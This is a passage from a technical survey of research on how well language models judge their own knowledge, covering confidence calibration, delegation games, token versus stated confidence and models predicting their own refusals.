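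Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually near 50%. Examples improved its calibration much more than its AUROC, which suggests that they mainly taught the models how to use the scale. Showing a model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, particularly with short answers.

Models were worse at judging their own answers than options written by people. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's mistakes tend to look plausible to it. They point out that their models had no explicit way of telling whether they had written a text. Chat models do, because the conversation format labels who wrote what, and these labels affect their confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that, on an open-ended version of MMLU, labelling an answer as the model's own rather than the user's raised confidence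 by up to 19.6% and expected calibration error (ECE) by up to 18.1%. The same bias appeared in multiple choice.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would know it. After training on trivia questions, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions, but only 0.61 on a passage-completion task. Training on both tasks raised the AUROC for passage completion to 0.85. In a comparison of two equally capable models with different training data, each was slightly better at predicting what it knew than what the other model knew.

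Most of this evidence comes from models that chose a letter without reasoning first. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that reasoning before choosing made models more confident, and raised their confidence most when they were wrong. Reasoning first also worsened calibration in most of the models tested. Good calibration in a direct multiple-choice test may therefore not carry over to models that reason before they answer.

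### The teammate game

Christopher Ackerman designed the Delegate Game, a test in which the model never has to state its confidence. He describes it in an interim report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know…*, and a later conference paper, *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*. The model first takes an ordinary test to establish which questions it gets right. In a new conversation, it sees 50 other questions and whether a teammate got each one right. It then sees questions from the first test again, one at a time, and either answers each one or passes it to the teammate. The aim is to get the team as many right answers as possible.

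A model that can predict which questions it would get wrong should delegate those. Its accuracy should then be higher on the questions it keeps than on the whole set. Ackerman calls the difference "accuracy lift".

In the interim report, eight of 11 models had a significant lift on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options. Only two had one on SimpleQA, where models answer with a short fact in their own words. Ackerman found this surprising because people can usually tell at once whether they know a fact, but may need to think before they know whether they can solve a science problem.

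The two sets differ in both the kind of knowledge they test and their answer format. To separate the effects of these differences, Ackerman converted each set to the other's format. He removed the options from GPQA and had a panel of other models mark the free answers. For SimpleQA, he had Claude Opus 4 write wrong options for the questions.

| | Four options | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Science reasoning | 8 of 11 models had a significant lift | Models did substantially worse than with options |
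| Facts | Several models that had failed with short answers now succeeded | 2 of 11 models had a significant lift |

Models' success at judging their own knowledge varied mostly with the question's format. If they were bad only at judging their knowledge of facts, they should have failed on facts and succeeded on reasoning in both formats.

### Why the gap shrinks with a different measure

Accuracy lift depends partly on how willing a model is to delegate, so it doesn't by itself show that models need options to judge what they know. Suppose three models have the same knowledge and the same internal signal of doubt, with a d' of 1.5. Each would get 100 of 200 questions right. They differ only in how strong the signal has to be before they delegate.

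| Model | Wrong answers delegated | Right answers delegated | Accuracy on questions it keeps | Lift | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to delegate | 40 | 4 | 96 of 156 (62%) | +12 points | 0.43 |
| Neutral | 77 | 23 | 77 of 100 (77%) | +27 points | 0.54 |
| Eager to delegate | 96 | 60 | 40 of 44 (91%) | +41 points | 0.43 |

The lift ranges from 12 to 41 points even though all three models have the same self-knowledge. The eager model has the largest lift but answers only 44 questions, so a real gain is harder to tell from chance, especially if the model also delegates many questions for reasons unrelated to doubt.

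The last column contains the measure that Ackerman used next, the Matthews correlation between delegating a question and having got it wrong in the ordinary test:

r = (AD − BC) / √[(A + B)(C + D)(A + C)(B + D)]

Here A is the number of questions the model delegates and would get wrong, B the number it delegates and would get right, C the number it keeps and gets wrong, and D the number it keeps and gets right. A value of 1 means that the model delegates every question it would get wrong and no others, and 0 means that its choices are unrelated to whether it would answer correctly.

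By this measure, the four question sets looked much more alike, and most models had a significant correlation on each. Models therefore don't need to see options to have some idea of what they know. The correlation depends on the threshold, falling from 0.54 to 0.43 in the table when the threshold moves, but it varies far less than the lift does. So Ackerman slightly overstates the case in arguing that differences in the correlation come only from how well a model uses its internal signal.

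The highest correlation was 0.32. At that level, a model that got half the questions right and delegated half of them would delegate 66% of the questions it got wrong and 34% of those it got right. This is well above chance but far from reliable. Ackerman regards 0.32 as a rough upper limit on introspection, because part of the correlation can come from visible features of a question, such as its length.

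### Delegating too much, too little, or changing the answer

Models failed on the short factual questions for different reasons. GPT-4o delegated too little, while Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet delegated too much. DeepSeek's model lost accuracy because, in the game, it often gave wrong answers to questions it had answered correctly in the ordinary test. Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash also lost accuracy this way, and they delegated too much.

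The format also affects how willing models are to delegate. Models tended to delegate too few reasoning questions, especially when they had to answer in their own words. Ackerman suggests that many models are overconfident by default, and that when none of the listed options looks familiar, they have a strong sign that they don't know the answer. He didn't test this explanation directly.

Changing answers also lowers accuracy more in free text than in multiple choice. Suppose a model keeps 50 questions and changes 15 of its answers, 6 of which were right. With four options, picking randomly among the other three would correct about 3 of the 9 wrong answers, so the model loses 3 right answers overall, or 6 percentage points. In free text, random replacements are almost never right, so it loses all 6, or 12 points. In the conference paper, models gave a different answer in the game to nearly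 30% of the questions they kept, although nothing in the prompt gave them a reason to.

### The revised results

For the conference paper, Ackerman tested 17 models and removed the influence of visible cues such as topic, length and the difficulty rating that people had given a question. The highest correlation between delegation and correctness was then 0.3. There was no significant difference between facts and reasoning (P = 0.32) or between multiple choice and short answers (P = 0.08). If format had no effect, a difference between formats at least this large would still arise by chance about 8% of the time. This result doesn't rule out an effect, and a larger study might well find one.

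For models that return token probabilities, Ackerman also measured how evenly each model spread its probability over the options in the ordinary test. This measure, called entropy, indicates how unsure the model was, whether or not its answer was right. Its correlation with delegation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. This was the strongest result for self-knowledge, but Ackerman could calculate it only for multiple choice, because free answers have no fixed list of options.

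Visible cues often predicted delegation as well as the models' own correctness did, and sometimes better. But nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation were misleading. For example, several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, even though they did better than average on those.

The game still seems better than asking for confidence directly. When Ackerman asked models to pick a range for how likely they were to be right, their replies mostly followed visible cues more closely, and entropy less closely, than their decisions to delegate did. In a simpler game, where models could pass on a question instead of handing it to a teammate, their choices also depended more on how difficult the question looked. In another version, where models decided whether to delegate before they could write an answer, most of those retested still showed some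 self-knowledge, but the effect was weaker.

Few models used this self-knowledge well. The team benefits only if it beats both the score it would get if the model always answered and the score if it always delegated. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved this, by 5.4 points on GPQA and by 8.6 on SimpleQA, the short factual questions on which most models had seemed to lack self-knowledge. OpenAI's models almost always had a significant bias towards answering. Ackerman thinks this may explain the poor result of GPT-5 without reasoning, which had the strongest bias of them.

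### The second-chance game

A model may know that it can answer a question without knowing which answer it will give. To test whether a model knows which answer it will give, Ackerman shows it a question from the ordinary test, tells it that its previous answer was wrong and asks for a different one. He doesn't show it the previous answer, so to avoid repeating itself, the model has to work out what it would have said.

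Some answers would change anyway because the prompt is different. In a control version, Ackerman therefore tells the model only that its answer was lost and asks it to choose again. The score is

(change rate in the game − change rate in the control) / (1 − change rate in the control)

If a model changes 20% of its answers in the control and 50% in the game, it scores 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375. A model that always avoided its previous answer would score 1. The best models achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement in the interim report and about half in the conference paper, which covers more models. The difference between answer formats was again not significant (P = 0.26).

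A model could also change its answers by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or making its choices noisier. Ackerman ruled out all three for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on both multiple-choice sets. For example, when GPT-4o changed its answer to a factual question, it picked its original second choice 73% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from picking at random among the three remaining options. These checks need token probabilities for a list of options, so they can't show whether models use the same strategy in free text.

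The models changed their answers more often when they had been unsure, which doesn't fit the idea that models simulate their own answers. A model that did this should be best at avoiding the answers it is sure to give.

Grok 3's apparent self-knowledge depended on the task. When it delegated a short-answer question, it sometimes added what it would have said, and this often matched its answer in the ordinary test. But on short-answer questions in the second-chance game, it did no better than the control at avoiding its likely answer.

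### Newer models

Nobody seems to have rerun the Delegate Game on 2026 models. In the closest follow-up, *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. After each forced-choice answer, he asked the model whether to keep or withdraw it. His main measure is the share of wrong answers withdrawn minus the share of right answers withdrawn.

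The average over five groups of tasks was +39 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and +28 for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged −1 because it kept almost all of its answers. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, although nearly all of them were right. The newer models differ greatly in how readily they withdraw answers, as Ackerman's models did in how readily they delegated.

High accuracy makes these figures fragile. Sonnet got 98% of one group of 88 items right, so its +93 points on that group depend on about two wrong answers. Without that group, its average would be +26.

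Cacioli also let models ask for a hint or decline before answering. A right answer after a hint earned only half the credit, so a model with a better than even chance of being right should answer directly. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each answered directly 98.6% of the time. Cacioli takes this as a sign that they can judge an answer afterwards but don't adjust beforehand, though they may have just made the sensible choice. All the questions in the five main groups were forced choices, so the experiment can't show how the models would do in free text.

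The decision to delegate is also easy to influence. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, let reasoning models either answer a question or call a tool for help. They inserted one sentence at the end of the model's reasoning, either "I feel confident in my answer." or "I do not feel confident in my answer." Across nine models from the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families, the rate of tool use was a median of 20.6 percentage points higher after the doubtful sentence than after the confident one. In the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, it was 53 to 70 points higher.

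If the models had weighed the inserted sentence against their own knowledge, it should mainly have changed wrong decisions. In the nine smaller models, a median of 42% of the changes matched what the model could do without help, only 2 percentage points more than expected by chance. The researchers supplied the sentence, so this doesn't measure the models' own doubts, but it shows that a few words can greatly change how readily models delegate without improving their choice of which questions to delegate.

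Guessing adds less to the scores of the most capable models. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall. Lucky guesses among four options would add only about 5 points for a model that knows 79% of the answers, compared with 15 for one that knows 40%.

A model's willingness to answer still affects its score. On the same test, two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and LFM3-1.7B comes next at 8%. A model that small is unlikely to have exceptional self-knowledge. It may just decline most questions, much as a model that delegates readily passes most of them to its teammate.

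## Can a model be overconfident by one reading of its confidence and underconfident by another?

It can, even on the same questions. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B factual questions that each had six correct answers, such as naming one person who won a certain award in a given period. The model was right 62% of the time, but its stated confidence averaged 92%, so it was overconfident by 31 percentage points. When confidence was instead measured by agreement, the share of repeated samples that give the same answer, it averaged 36%, and the model was underconfident by 26 points.

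Agreement is low on questions with several correct answers because the model's samples are split among them. In an example from the paper, a model names a correct over-the-counter headache drug in 18 of 20 samples, 6 of them acetaminophen and 12 ibuprofen. Measured by agreement, its confidence in "acetaminophen" is only 6/20, or 0.30. On questions with a single correct answer, Llama's agreement averaged 51%, close to its accuracy of 48%, while its stated confidence was 95%.

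Stated confidence and token confidence can also differ. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above token confidence on the same questions. These averages exclude prompt wordings for which fewer than 80% of replies contained a readable confidence, a share that fell as low as 29% for a Mistral model.

Whether token confidence is better calibrated than stated confidence may depend on the language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 0.231 for both in English. In African languages, the error was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token confidence. But the two kinds of confidence came from separate prompts, which could produce different answers.

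The scoring method can create a disagreement between two measures of confidence. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers classified stated confidence and a behavioural measure of confidence as "high" or "low", with a cutoff at 0.5. Of 831 questions, 90 had low stated and high behavioural confidence, and only 9 had the reverse, which made the models seem to hedge far too much. But in eight of nine test conditions, the recalibrated stated confidence never rose above 0.5, so it could never count as high. Without the cutoff, the average difference between the two measures was −0.006.

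### The same answer after a different prompt

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, removed most of these complications by keeping the answers fixed. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, giving 20 settings of 734 to 1,155 questions each. One prompt asked for the model's best guess, as short as possible, and the probability that it was correct. The answer, its stated confidence and its label of right or wrong then stayed the same throughout.

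The only thing that changed was the text before the answer when they computed token confidence. To do this, they gave the model some text, added the answer and calculated how probable the model found each token, which is a word or part of a word. They then took the geometric mean, so that long answers wouldn't score lower just for being long:

token confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ)^(1/k)

Here p₁ to pₖ are the probabilities of the answer's k tokens. A two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 has a token confidence of √0.36 = 0.60.

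In the bare context, the answer followed only the question and the word "Answer:". In the original context, the answer followed the prompt that had produced it. The table shows averages over the 20 settings.

| | Token confidence, bare context | Token confidence, original context | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.149 | 0.732 | – |
| Settings where the average was below accuracy | 18 | 0 | – |
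| ECE | 0.309 | 0.308 | 0.433 |
| AUROC | 0.568 | 0.757 | 0.702 |

The models were underconfident in 18 of the 20 settings by the first reading and overconfident in all 20 by the second, although they had given the same answers. The average expected calibration error (ECE) hardly differs, because it ignores the direction of the errors and their sizes happen to be about equal in the two contexts.

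That average hides big changes within settings. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, states 90% confidence on every answer, and has a token confidence of 0.15 on every answer in the bare context and 0.73 in the original one. Its ECE is 0.20 for stated confidence, 0.55 for token confidence in the bare context and 0.03 for token confidence in the original context. Stated confidence is therefore better calibrated than token confidence in the bare context, but worse calibrated than token confidence in the original one. If the model is right only 30% of the time, the errors are 0.60, 0.15 and 0.43 in the same order, so token confidence is better calibrated than stated confidence in both contexts, and its error is smaller in the bare one.

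Kim and Kang found this pattern in their data. Token confidence was better calibrated in the original context in eight of the ten settings with accuracy above 50%, and in none of the settings with lower accuracy.

The calibration gap is the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence minus that of token confidence. Its size averaged 0.304 in the bare context. Switching to the original context changed the gap by 0.287 on average, almost as much as its average size in the bare context. In 8 of the 20 settings, the switch changed which kind of confidence was better calibrated, counting only cases where the 95% interval for the gap excluded zero in both contexts.

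How strictly the researchers mark answers also affects the ECE gap, but mainly in the bare context. When Kim and Kang required an exact match with a reference answer, accuracy fell from 49% to 39% in the 15 settings they compared. In the bare context, this changed the gap by 0.181, because accuracy fell towards the low token confidence and away from the high stated confidence. In the original context, both confidence scores were above accuracy, so both errors grew by about the same amount and the gap changed by only 0.005.

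The shift between contexts was at least as large in four bigger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. It was about half as large in base models without chat training, but these often ignored the requested format, and many of their replies had to be dropped. Kim and Kang tested only open models, with short answers in English and no reasoning beforehand, so the size of the effect in the newest closed models is unknown.

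### Why the ranking changes as well as the scale

ECE can change just because all the confidences rise or fall together. AUROC depends only on which answers have higher confidence than others, so it can't change for that reason. Suppose two right answers have token confidences of 0.20 and 0.05, and two wrong ones have 0.10 and 0.02. The right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four right-wrong pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Multiplying every confidence by four makes the model look much more confident, but AUROC is still 0.75. It can rise to 1 only if the right answer that started at 0.05 gets a higher confidence than the wrong one that started at 0.10.

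In Kim and Kang's experiment, token confidence had a higher AUROC in the original context than in the bare one in all 20 settings. The average difference was 0.189, so the change of context must have altered how token confidence ranked the answers. Stated confidence ranked the answers better than token confidence did in the bare context, but slightly worse in the original one. By AUROC too, the better-scoring type of confidence changed with the context in 8 settings.

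Recalibration can't make the two readings equivalent. Kim and Kang fitted a curve in one context to convert token confidence into the observed chance of being right, then applied it to the same answers in the other context. In every setting and in both directions, its predictions were worse than those from a curve fitted in that other context. Even with its own curve, the bare context gave less accurate predictions than the other one.

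Confidence is high in the original context partly because the models always picked the most probable next token, so an answer is likely to have high probability under the prompt that produced it. To measure this effect, Kim and Kang obtained a second answer to each question with a prompt that asked only for a short guess. The two answers had nearly the same token confidence in the bare context, but in the original context the original answer scored 0.187 higher on average.

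### Which part of the prompt matters

The two contexts differ in several ways, so Kim and Kang also added the parts of the original prompt one at a time. In each row below, the fixed answer follows the label "Guess:".

| Text before the answer | Average token confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.229 | 0.611 |
| An instruction to give only a short guess | 0.582 | 0.719 |
| The original prompt without its request for a probability | 0.663 | 0.759 |
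| The full original prompt | 0.732 | 0.757 |

The biggest change came from telling the model to give only a short guess. This is probably because a chat model often answers a bare question in a full sentence, so a reply that starts with the answer itself has a low probability however well the model knows the fact. Asking for a probability raised token confidence by another 0.07 but barely changed the ranking. The size of each step depends on the order in which the parts are added, so the table doesn't give each part a fixed share of the effect.

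The ablation also makes the main result look weaker. If the comparison starts from the prompt with the short-guess instruction instead of the bare question, the shift to the original context is 0.113 in ECE and 0.050 in AUROC, and no setting has a clear flip. Someone comparing stated and token confidence could easily start from either prompt, since neither includes a request for confidence. Yet switching between these two prompts changed which score was better calibrated in four settings and which ranked answers better in three.

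Multiple choice seems to reduce the problem. On the two datasets with answer options, the change of context moved the AUROC gap by only 0.043 on average and never changed which score ranked answers better. The ECE gap moved by at most 0.057 in four models, but by 0.148 and 0.343 in Qwen3.5-9B. The improvement may come from shorter replies rather than from the answer options, since both multiple-choice prompts told the model to reply with a letter, and in free text a short-guess instruction had already reduced the AUROC shift to 0.050.

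### The model's own answer or the user's

Stated confidence also depends on context, including who appears to have given the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested six open models by showing them each MMLU question with its four options and asking how confident they were in each option in turn. The option appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message. The model's "own" answers were inserted rather than generated by the model, so at most one of the four was the answer it would have picked.

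Confidence was measured in three ways: the probability the model gave to "True" when asked if the answer was correct, a percentage it stated, and its choice from seven expressions ranging from "very low" to "very high". The table shows how much higher confidence was when the answer was presented as the model's own.

| How they measured confidence | Confidence, six open models | ECE, six open models | Confidence, GPT-5.2 | ECE, GPT-5.2 |
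|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" | +16 points | +0.10 | +8 points | +0.08 |
| Percentage | +18 points | +0.18 | +11 points | +0.09 |
| Words | +27 points | +0.26 | +22 points | +0.11 |

We would expect the opposite from a model that flatters its user. The researchers suggest that a model trusts an answer attributed to it because it would not have given that answer unless it was confident. The wording of the question also changed slightly with the label, from whether "your answer" was correct to whether "the answer" was, which may account for some of the difference.

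Exactly one of the four options was correct, so the confidence in the four should have added up to 100%, but it always added up to more. The average total ranged from about 198% to 315% for the models' own answers and from about 135% to 243% for the user's, depending on how the researchers asked.

These totals show that the models were overconfident, however much they knew about the questions. One option in four is right, so average confidence across the options should be 25%. A total of 315% means an average of 79%, which is 54 points too high. Even the lowest total, 135%, means an average of 34%, which is 9 points too high. Reading confidence from the probabilities of the four letters, as Kadavath and colleagues did, can't produce this kind of overconfidence, because those probabilities can't add up to more than 100%.

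The researchers recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking the model how confident it is. This lowers ECE, but so would any change that made an overconfident model less confident, so a lower ECE alone doesn't show that the model is better at recognising its errors. The method may also help with that, since for one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when they were presented as the user's and as high as 60% when they were presented as the model's own.

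Models can favour their own answers even when those answers aren't labelled as theirs. In a separate test, Kim and Kang asked models to rate answers without saying where they came from. On questions a model had got wrong, it was 4 points more confident in its own wrong answer than in another model's wrong answer, and about as confident in its own answer as in the correct one. The likely cause is that the model believes the answer, since it had no information about who wrote it.

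The wording of a correct answer affected the models' confidence more than its correctness did. On trivia questions, the models were 11 points more confident in the reference form of a correct answer than in another accepted name for the same thing. Across all datasets, they were only 6 points more confident in correct answers in their reference form than in plausible wrong ones. When Kim and Kang used the other accepted name on the trivia questions, the models were 2 points more confident in the wrong answers. Wildly wrong answers, such as the answer to a different question, received low confidence, 18% on average.

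### Rating one answer or choosing between two

Models tend to use only a few values when they rate their confidence. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model had to express its certainty in words, by abstaining, or as a number. When it should have been uncertain, it expressed certainty 14% of the time in words, 27% of the time when it could abstain, and 80% of the time with numbers. It tended to give a 5, meaning "certain", whether or not it should have been certain.

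Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, note that GPT-4 gave a confidence of exactly 0.9 for half of the examples in an earlier test. Repeating one value so often limits how well confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones. If half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones get 0.9, a quarter of all pairs of a right and a wrong answer are ties. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC can't exceed 0.875 even if the model ranks everything else perfectly.

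They therefore showed models two questions with the models' own answers and asked which one they were more confident of having answered correctly. Each question met several others, and a method for rating players in a tournament turned the choices into scores. One such method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that question i beats question j with probability

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

and finds the scores s that best fit all the choices. A question with a score of 3 would win against one with a score of 1 three quarters of the time.

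They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 14 sets of multiple-choice questions. To measure how useful the scores were, they let each model skip the questions it was least sure of and averaged its accuracy over every possible number of skipped questions. Paired choices beat direct ratings by 3.5% on average, and beat a method that combines 15 sampled answers and ratings by 1.7%, so the gain isn't only due to asking more often. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though, the sampling method did slightly better. As with paired questions about behaviour, the result is a ranking, which doesn't show how likely any answer is to be right.

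If ratings and choices draw on the same information, training a model on one should improve the other. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, tested this with GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. They sampled ten answers to each training question and calculated the share that matched the most common answer. For ratings, they trained the model to state the accuracy typical of questions with that level of agreement, and for choices, to pick the question with the higher agreement. The training questions covered academic subjects, mathematics and trivia. The table shows how GPT-4.1-mini did on three unfamiliar datasets.

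| Test | Before training | Trained on ratings | Trained on choices | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, common misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Rating, medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Rating, law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Choice, common misconceptions | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Choice, medicine | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Choice, law | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

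Ratings are scored by AUROC, and choices by the share of pairs in which the model picked the question with the higher agreement. Chance is 0.5 for both. Training on one task improved scores on that task but not on the other, while training on both gave the best scores on both. In Llama 3.1 70B, gains on one task also mostly failed to carry over to the other. Training on both improved its ratings, but its choices were slightly worse than after training on choices alone (0.66 against 0.69).

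Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learn rating and choosing as separate routines. The evidence for this is weaker if a choice is scored by whether the model picked the question it answered correctly. By that measure, GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.61 on the three datasets before training, 0.64 after training on ratings and 0.67 after training on choices. On the medical questions, training on ratings raised the score significantly, from 0.66 to 0.74, so some of the improvement in rating may have carried over to choosing.

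The tasks also differed in timing: the model rated its confidence after giving an answer, but chose between two questions before answering either. The training could have failed to transfer because judging an answer is different from predicting whether you will get one right, rather than because numbers and choices rely on different knowledge. A fairer test would have the model answer both questions before choosing, as Shrivastava and colleagues did. Even if both tasks use the same information, the training may have taught the model to express it in only one format.

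### What a model learns when it is trained to predict its accuracy

Steyvers and colleagues trained their models on agreement between answers. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict accuracy, but found that the models often learned to predict agreement anyway.

Yax and colleagues had models predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them, without any written reasoning. The researchers defined accuracy as the probability the model assigned to the correct option. Before training, the percentages the models wrote correlated at only 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics held out of training.

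That comparison changes the format as well as the training. The untrained models wrote out a number, while the researchers used an added component called a probe to read the trained models' predictions from their activations. The training also left these models unable to answer questions, so the predictions came from an altered copy of each model. Yax and colleagues acknowledge the difference in format. The result doesn't show how well a model could learn to state its accuracy in words.

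To find out what the models had learned, the researchers compared the predictions with accuracy and with a measure of how concentrated each model's answers were:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the probabilities over them. If a model puts all its probability on the right option, both accuracy and consistency are 1. If it spreads its probability evenly over four options, accuracy is 0.25 and consistency is 0. Accuracy and consistency differ most when the model puts all its probability on one wrong option, which gives an accuracy of 0 and a consistency of 1.

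Yax and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions and tested it on other medical topics. Its predictions of its own accuracy correlated at 0.94 with the consistency of its answers and at 0.81 with its actual accuracy. The same predictions were slightly underconfident on questions where its accuracy was middling and very overconfident on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, although its actual accuracy on many questions was close to zero.

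When the same model was trained and tested on arithmetic, however, its predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The test questions were multiplications by a single digit, and the training data included harder multiplications as well as additions and subtractions of the same size. When the models trained on arithmetic were tested on science and medicine, their predictions followed consistency again. In general, the further a question was from the training data, the more the prediction resembled consistency.

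Yax and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two sources of information. One is how settled the model's answer is, which the model can use on any topic. The other is its track record on familiar kinds of question, which an outside observer could also learn. Only the first would be a candidate for privileged access, and the experiment didn't test whether another model could learn to predict it equally well.

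Because the probe was at the end of the network, the researchers also checked whether it was just reading consistency off the model's output. With the probe in the middle, the correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, but the predictions still followed consistency. On arithmetic, the probe largely lost its ability to track accuracy more closely than consistency.

A model that holds a false belief as firmly as a true one may have no internal sign that it is wrong, and training it to report its confidence wouldn't supply one. Consistency can also understate how confident a model should be. These questions each had one correct answer, but on Wang and colleagues' questions with six, a model that spread its probability over several correct answers would look unsure.

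## For which kinds of item are self-predictions accurate?

The accuracy of a model's self-predictions, like its confidence, depends on how consistently it behaves. Models predict their own refusals very accurately for requests that they always answer or always refuse, and much less accurately for requests that they only sometimes refuse.

### Clear and borderline requests

Gondil assembled 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, such as weapons, fraud and self-harm. The requests cover five levels of harm, from safe educational questions to clearly harmful requests, and each has three phrasings. Four models predicted whether they would refuse each request and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then received the request itself in a fresh conversation. Gondil's automatic classifier sorted the replies into full refusals, partial refusals, partial compliance and full compliance, and the main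 analysis counts the first two as refusals.

The table shows how often the predictions were right, with the requests grouped by how often the model refused them. With three phrasings, the four groups correspond to no refusals, one, two and three. (Llama answered some extra phrasings, so its groups are less exact.)

| Refusal rate of the request | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
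|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 93.8% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 68.7% |
| 20–40% | 75.0% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
| 60–80% | 75.0% | 78.8% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| 80–100% | 100% | 96.5% | 95.8% | 98.9% |
| All requests | 93.0% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 80.0% |

Sonnet 4.5's confidence was somewhat useful for identifying which predictions were likely to be wrong. It gave 85% of its predictions the highest confidence, and 98.3% of those were right, compared with about 80% of the rest. Llama's confidence was misleading. Its most confident predictions were right 76.3% of the time, compared with about 94% for the rest. The two approximate figures are derived by subtraction.

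The hardest topics to predict differed between models. Both Claude models' self-predictions about hate speech were at least 98.9% accurate, while GPT-5.2's were 82.2% accurate, its lowest result on any topic. Testing one model therefore doesn't show which topics are easy for other models to predict.

### How much of the difficulty is built in?

The drop at the boundary is partly a result of the grouping. If a model refuses one phrasing out of three and makes the same prediction for all of them, it can be right at most 67% of the time. To do better, it has to predict which phrasing it will refuse. Sonnet 4.5 scored 11 points above 67%, and GPT-5.2 scored about 67%. Each Claude model had only 32 to 38 boundary requests, so even the 11-point difference is uncertain.

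Chance also affects which group a request ends up in. Suppose a model refuses a request 20% of the time, however it is phrased, and always predicts that it will comply. In three replies, it has a 51% chance of never refusing, which puts the request in the first group with 100% of predictions correct. It has a 38% chance of refusing once, which puts the request in the second group with 67% correct, even though the model's self-knowledge is the same.

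Gondil also reports that GPT-5.2's d' fell by 71% at the boundary, from 1.78 on the first group to 0.51 on the second. But the model refused no requests in the first group, so there were no hits or misses and d' is undefined. The 1.78 seems to come from a correction that adds half a case to each count to avoid infinite values. With no refusals, the correction sets the hit rate at 0.5/1 = 0.5, and z(0.5) is 0, so the d' of about 1.8 comes entirely from the false alarm rate of about 3.7%. The reported fall in d' is therefore unreliable, although accuracy did fall.

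Three replies per request are too few to show whether a model is ambivalent, because the measured refusal rate can hardly fall between 40% and 60%. Gondil found practically no requests in that range and concluded from this that the models are rarely ambivalent.

The five harm levels avoid this problem because Gondil assigned them before testing the models. Sonnet 4's self-predictions were wrong for 9.0% of the "borderline" requests at level 3 and 20.7% of the "likely harmful" ones at level 4. The models refused only 0.3% of level 3 requests but 57% of level 4 requests, so despite the labels, the level with the more uncertain outcomes was level 4, which was also harder to predict.

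The order reverses if we measure skill, which is how much more accurate Sonnet 4 is than a rule that always predicts the more common outcome. If those refusal rates also hold for Sonnet 4 alone, always predicting compliance would be right 99.7% of the time on the easy requests at level 3, which is 9 points better than Sonnet 4. On the hard requests at level 4, always predicting refusal would be right 57% of the time, which is 22 points worse than Sonnet 4.

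### The mix of items

Overall accuracy is an average over the items that the researcher happened to include:

accuracy = (share of clear items × accuracy on them) + (share of boundary items × accuracy on them)

Suppose a model predicts its own behavior correctly on 97% of clear items and 70% of boundary items. If 90% of the items are clear, it scores 0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 70 = 94.3%. If half of them are clear, it scores 83.5%. A researcher could raise the score by almost 11 points just by adding clear items.

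Using the same requests for every model doesn't remove the effect, because a request can be borderline for one model and clear for another. GPT-5.2 had 75 boundary requests out of 300, about twice as many as either Claude model. With as many boundary requests and the same accuracy in each group, Sonnet 4.5 would have scored about 93%, and its lead over GPT-5.2 would have been about 4 points instead of 7. Part of its lead therefore comes from more consistent behaviour, which is easier to predict regardless of a model's self-knowledge.

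### Which of two models knows itself better?

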